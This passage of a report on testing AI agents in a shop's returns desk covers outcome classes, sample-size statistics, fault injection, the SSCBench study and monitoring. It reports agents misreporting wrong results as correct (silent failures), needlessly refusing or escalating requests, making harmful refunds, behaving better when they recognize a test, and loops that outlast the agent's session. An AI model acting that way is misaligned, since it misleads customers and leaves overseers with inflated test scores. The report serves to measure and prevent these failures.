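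One recommendation is to store the random seed, the tool replies and the injected fault for each failure, so that developers can replay the run after a change. As stored failures accumulate, developers can sort them by the contract broken, the type of action, the part of the system and the kind of fault, then keep the smallest set that covers every important kind of failure. A replay may stop matching if the new version makes a call that the old one never made, because no stored reply exists for that call.

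### Sorting runs by outcome

A single success rate combines failures that have very different consequences. Testers can sort runs into these classes instead:

- Success: the agent completes the task, and the database and its messages to the customer are correct.
- Correct refusal or escalation: the agent declines a forbidden request, or passes an unclear one to a person.
- Needless refusal or escalation: the agent gives up on a request that it should have completed.
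- Silent failure: the agent reports a wrong or missing result as if it were right.
- Stopped by a bound: the harness ends the run at a set limit.
- Harmful side effect: the agent changes something that is hard to undo, such as paying the wrong person.

A run can fit several classes. For example, an agent might refund 540.40 and then loop until it reaches its turn limit. The tester should count such a run once, under its worst outcome, and record separately whether a limit ended it.

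Here are invented results for two versions of the returns desk:

| Outcome | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 880 | 880 |
| Correct refusal or escalation | 60 | 60 |
| Needless refusal or escalation | 40 | 5 |
| Silent failure | 15 | 5 |
| Stopped by a bound | 2 | 45 |
| Harmful side effect | 3 | 5 |

Both versions handle 94% of requests correctly, but B gets stuck far more often, with 45 stopped runs to A's two. If, as before, a normal run of five turns uses 15,000 tokens and a stopped run of 30 turns uses 465,000, stopped runs use 59% of B's tokens and 6% of A's.

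The final outcome can also hide a loop if the harness transfers the customer to a person when a run reaches its limit, as many developers would have it do. If a person should have handled the request anyway, a program that checks only the final state would record a correct escalation, although the agent never decided to escalate. The tester has to record which limit ended the run and at which turn.

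An agent stopped at the step limit may have been about to finish rather than stuck in a loop. Rerunning some of the stopped cases with a higher limit shows how many were only slow. Paduraru and colleagues measure a non-termination rate, the share of runs that don't end within a set number of steps. Two versions can be compared on this rate only if both had the same step limit.

### How many runs are enough

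Suppose a tester sees no loops at all in n independent runs. If the true loop rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a loop | Upper limit for the loop rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
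| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A tester therefore needs about 300 runs, all free of loops, to exclude a loop rate of 1%. If one run loops, excluding the same rate takes about 470 runs. Ten clean repeats of one edge case, as in the suite above, are compatible with a failure rate of one in four.

Repeating the same tasks makes the evidence weaker than the table suggests. The 300 standard runs consist of 60 requests with five attempts each, and attempts at the same request tend to end alike. If ρ is the correlation between them and m is the number of attempts per request, the runs are worth roughly

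n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs count as 100, and the upper limit rises to 3%. For finding rare loops, 300 different requests would be better than 60 requests repeated five times. Repeats are still necessary for measuring consistency.

The limit also applies only to the mix of requests in the suite. A shop whose customers send more unusual requests could see more loops.

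Chance affects comparisons between versions as well. Detecting a rise in the loop rate from 1% to 3% takes about 770 independent runs of each version, if the tester wants an 80% chance of noticing it. A strict rule for blocking new versions can easily go wrong with fewer. Suppose the suite has 100 fault tests, an unchanged agent passes each one 99% of the time, and any failure blocks the release. The chance of blocking an agent that is no worse than before is

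1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Paduraru and colleagues define a regression rate as the share of tasks passed by the old version that the new one fails. If both versions pass each task 90% of the time, this rate will average 10% although nothing has changed. They therefore suggest accepting changes within a statistical tolerance that developers set in advance.

They also propose a version of pass@k, which suits a returns desk badly because the customer gets only one attempt.

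### Testing factors in pairs

The number of possible tests grows by multiplication. With three fault types, three levels of persistence and three agents that could meet the fault, there are 27 combinations. Software testers often reduce such numbers by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Here, nine tests are enough. Each cell of the table names the agent that meets the fault:

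| | One call only | On and off | Until the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Order reader | Policy checker | Refund agent |
| Stale record | Policy checker | Refund agent | Order reader |
| Permission denied | Refund agent | Order reader | Policy checker |

Every agent meets every fault type once and every level of persistence once.

The saving increases with more factors. Six kinds of request, five fault types, three levels of persistence, three agents and two languages give 540 combinations. Covering every pair of values takes at least 30 tests, because each of the six requests has to be tested with each of the five faults. Thirty tests are also enough, and the suite uses those 30 combinations. Running all 540 combinations 300 times each would take 162,000 runs, while running the 30 combinations ten times each takes 300 runs.

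Pairwise testing can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. If the refund agent loops only when a stale record lasts until the end of the run, the nine tests above won't find it, because they give that agent a stale record only intermittently. Testers should add such combinations by hand when they have reason to expect trouble or when a mistake would be serious. With only two factors, they can often test every combination. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel checked for leaks of restricted data with seven user accounts and four subject areas, or 28 combinations.

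### What a failed fault test proves

A planted fault can lead to the same wrong answer for different reasons. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with shop and airline tasks from τ-bench. In one type of test, a customer asks to change a flight reservation. The fault injector blocks the change, but the tool reports success. If the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, it has adopted the fault.

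The agent could have discovered the problem by reading the reservation again. A test that records only the false success message can't distinguish an agent that reread the reservation and overlooked the evidence from one that never reread it.

He and colleagues prepared 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults. The faults were the blocked change, an altered return date, a wrong payment type and a wrong option for an ordered item. They accepted a case only after showing that an agent could find the contradicting evidence through its normal tools before it had to use the false information. They ran a faulted task only with agents that had first solved the clean version. Five models produced 1,191 faulted runs.

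For the blocked change, the main analysis covers 141 runs, and agents adopted the fault in 101 of them, or 72%. The published counts allow a breakdown by when the agent saw the true reservation:

| When the agent saw the true reservation | Runs | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before it first used the false report | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Only afterward | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

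An agent that has seen no evidence against a tool's report is almost certain to believe it. The 72% therefore mostly measures how often agents failed to check in time. Only 17 runs support the stronger claim that an agent relied on a false report despite evidence against it.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra got the same score, since both adopted the fault in every run, but they needed different repairs. DeepSeek never reread the reservation in any of its 30 runs. Terra reread it in 22 of 25 runs, but in 20 of those it had already used the false report. A developer could have DeepSeek's harness read back every change, whereas Terra mainly needs to check before it writes to the customer. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation first in all 29 runs and adopted the fault once.

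The results also depended on a small detail of the test interface. In a separate comparison of 115 pairs of runs, He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back. Agents then read it back in 18 runs instead of 61, and the number of runs in which they adopted the fault rose from 76 (66%) to all 115.

The test with the altered return date did show a failure to notice a contradiction. The false date conflicted with the outbound flight in the same tool reply, so agents had the evidence from the start, yet they adopted the date in all 149 runs. Averaging this result with those for the blocked changes would combine two weaknesses that need different remedies.

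An agent that makes the mistake may still correct it later. In 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the true reservation too late, it no longer stood by the false report at the end, but in 14 of the 17 runs where it had seen the reservation in time and still adopted the fault, it did. A corrected message doesn't restore a seat that the customer has lost in the meantime, so He and colleagues recommend measuring prevention, correction and repair separately.

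These comparisons don't prove that seeing the evidence caused agents to do better, because agents that check may differ in other ways. The results also cover only four faults in two simulated businesses.

### What a passed fault test proves

An agent can pass a fault test because the fault never reached it. He et al. confirmed that the fault reached the agent in 1,189 of their 1,191 runs. Other testers can't assume the same of their own tests. In Rabanser et al.'s pseudocode, for example, the injector's own retries would have kept most faults from reaching the agent.

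A fault can also reach the agent and have no effect because the agent never uses the altered information, as happened in five of 96 runs with a wrong item option. Counting these runs as passes would make the agent look more robust than the evidence supports, and excluding them changes the denominator, so a report should state how many there were.

An agent that uses the right information may have done so by luck. To test this, He and colleagues changed the true record so that it agreed with the false report. In 56 pairs of runs with blocked changes, the number of agents that adopted the fault rose from 47 to all 56, so the nine that had avoided it evidently relied on the contradiction between the record and the report.

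### Whether a model can score the runs

A language model can read thousands of traces, but it may not measure what the tester wants. A study by He and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human labels for 120 faulted runs. Three people labeled each run independently, and their agreement on whether the agent had adopted the fault was almost perfect (0.97). A fourth person settled the disagreements.

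Each method's F1 score combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that it finds. A model judge given only the trace, the tools and the policy scored 0.64. With a description of the fault and the evidence against it, the judge scored 0.82. But agents had adopted the fault in 88 of the 120 runs, so a program that labeled every run as adopting the fault would have scored 0.85.

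The better-informed judge found 83% of the runs where the agent had adopted the fault. It also raised a false alarm in 16 of the 20 runs where the agent had not adopted the fault and the judge gave a verdict. It would therefore report adoption in about 80% of runs by agents that never adopted the fault and 83% of runs by agents that always did. The judge seems to have detected that a run contained a fault, which the tester already knew, rather than whether the agent adopted it. The sample of 20 is small, but a tester should check for this problem before using a judge to compare agents.

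He and colleagues adapted AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed runs, and their version missed most silent failures, in which the agent believed a false report and never checked it. It found 9% of these, compared with more than 90% of the cases in which evidence against the report reached the agent before or after the agent first used it. In a silent failure, the trace contains no such evidence, so a judge that reads only the trace has the same false report as the agent and nothing to check it against.

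Checking the shop's database avoids this problem, because a few lines of code can compare the reservation with the agent's last message and detect the mismatch every time. IMDA also suggests using fixed rules for structured tool calls and a model or a person for unstructured reasoning. People should still label a sample that includes faulted runs in which the agent behaved correctly, because a judge's errors may be concentrated in those runs.

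### Realistic faults and agents that recognize a test

Injected faults are usually simpler than real ones. A test may break one tool while everything else works, but a real outage can affect the order database, the refund tool and the transfer to a human employee at the same time. An injected permission error may disappear on a retry, as in Mazumder and Lia's tests. Testers can make faults more realistic by copying error messages, delays and groups of simultaneous failures from the shop's logs.

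IMDA advises organizations to weigh the realism of a test against the danger of giving an untested agent access to tools that affect the real world. In one of its case studies, Google and Singaporean government agencies let a computer-using agent test actual chatbots, some of them in a staging environment (a separate copy for testing). The agent had to deal with usage limits and slow loading, so the test also showed how it copes with obstacles that nobody designed. AWS suggests that a shared staging environment catches new problems sooner, while a separate environment for fault injection limits the damage from exploratory tests.

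An agent might also behave differently because its input looks like a test. Invented customer names, a database with only three orders or an error message that mentions an injector could give this away. A model that infers it's being tested might check its work more carefully than it would for a customer, and the suite would then underestimate failures. The read-back cue experiment by He and colleagues shows how strongly a small difference in the interface can affect checking, although it didn't study test recognition.

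Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. A stronger check is to run the same cases twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with records that resemble real ones. If the agent does better with the obvious signs, the suite's scores are probably too high. It also helps to compare the suite's results with a sample of real conversations, although the results may also differ because real customers make different requests.

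### Tests or runtime limits

A suite of 1,000 runs would cost $150 at an average of 50,000 tokens per run and $3 per million tokens. People's time costs more. Reading 100 of the traces would take 45 hours at the pace of the Who&When annotators, who spent about 27 minutes per log. People also have to write the cases, build a copy of the shop's systems and keep both up to date.

A limit on turns is much cheaper, and it also ends loops that testers didn't anticipate. Suppose the returns desk handles 100,000 requests a year and 1% of them loop. If a limit stops each loop after 465,000 tokens, the loops use 465 million tokens a year. The overnight loop of short sessions reportedly used about 400 million. With an effective limit, a year of loops might therefore use only slightly more tokens than a single loop without one.

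There is a strong case for handling loops with limits rather than tests. Even after 300 runs without a loop, the true rate could still be nearly 1%, but a harness can cap the cost of each loop whatever the rate is. A high loop rate still needs fixing, because a limit doesn't help the customer whose run it stops. The shop can measure that rate in normal operation by counting how often the limit ends a run.

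Limits do little to prevent wrong refunds, because a refund takes only one call. If one request in 1,000 leads to a refund of $540.40 instead of $54.04, the shop loses about $48,600 a year, while the capped loops cost about $1,400 at $3 per million tokens. Testing should therefore focus mainly on silent failures and harmful side effects. What the tests find can become a fixed check, such as comparing every refund with the order record.

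The limits also need testing, but this takes little compute because it doesn't require a real model. The tester can replace the model with a short script that always requests the same failing call. The script behaves identically every time, so if the harness does too, a few runs are enough for each limit. The tests should also cover the ways loops have continued despite limits in the past, including when every message started a new session and when background programs kept running after the agent stopped.

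Monitoring catches problems that tests and limits miss. IMDA calls testing before deployment a useful baseline but says it needs to be paired with continuous monitoring, because failures among several agents may appear only over time and under realistic conditions. It suggests an alert when an agent repeats tool calls too many times within a set period. Staff could review minor alerts later, while a serious alert could halt the agent until a person has reviewed it.

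Alerts also take staff time. If 1% of 100,000 runs loop, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs raises 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones. Testers can measure the false alarm rate beforehand by running the detector on the clean runs in the test suite.

IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually, starting with experienced users, safer tools or less critical systems. The returns desk could begin with a person approving every refund. If the first 300 requests pass without a wrong amount, the upper limit on the error rate is again about 1%, this time for real customer requests. IMDA lists model updates and tool changes among the events that should trigger a new review. After either one, the results from those 300 requests no longer describe the system in use.
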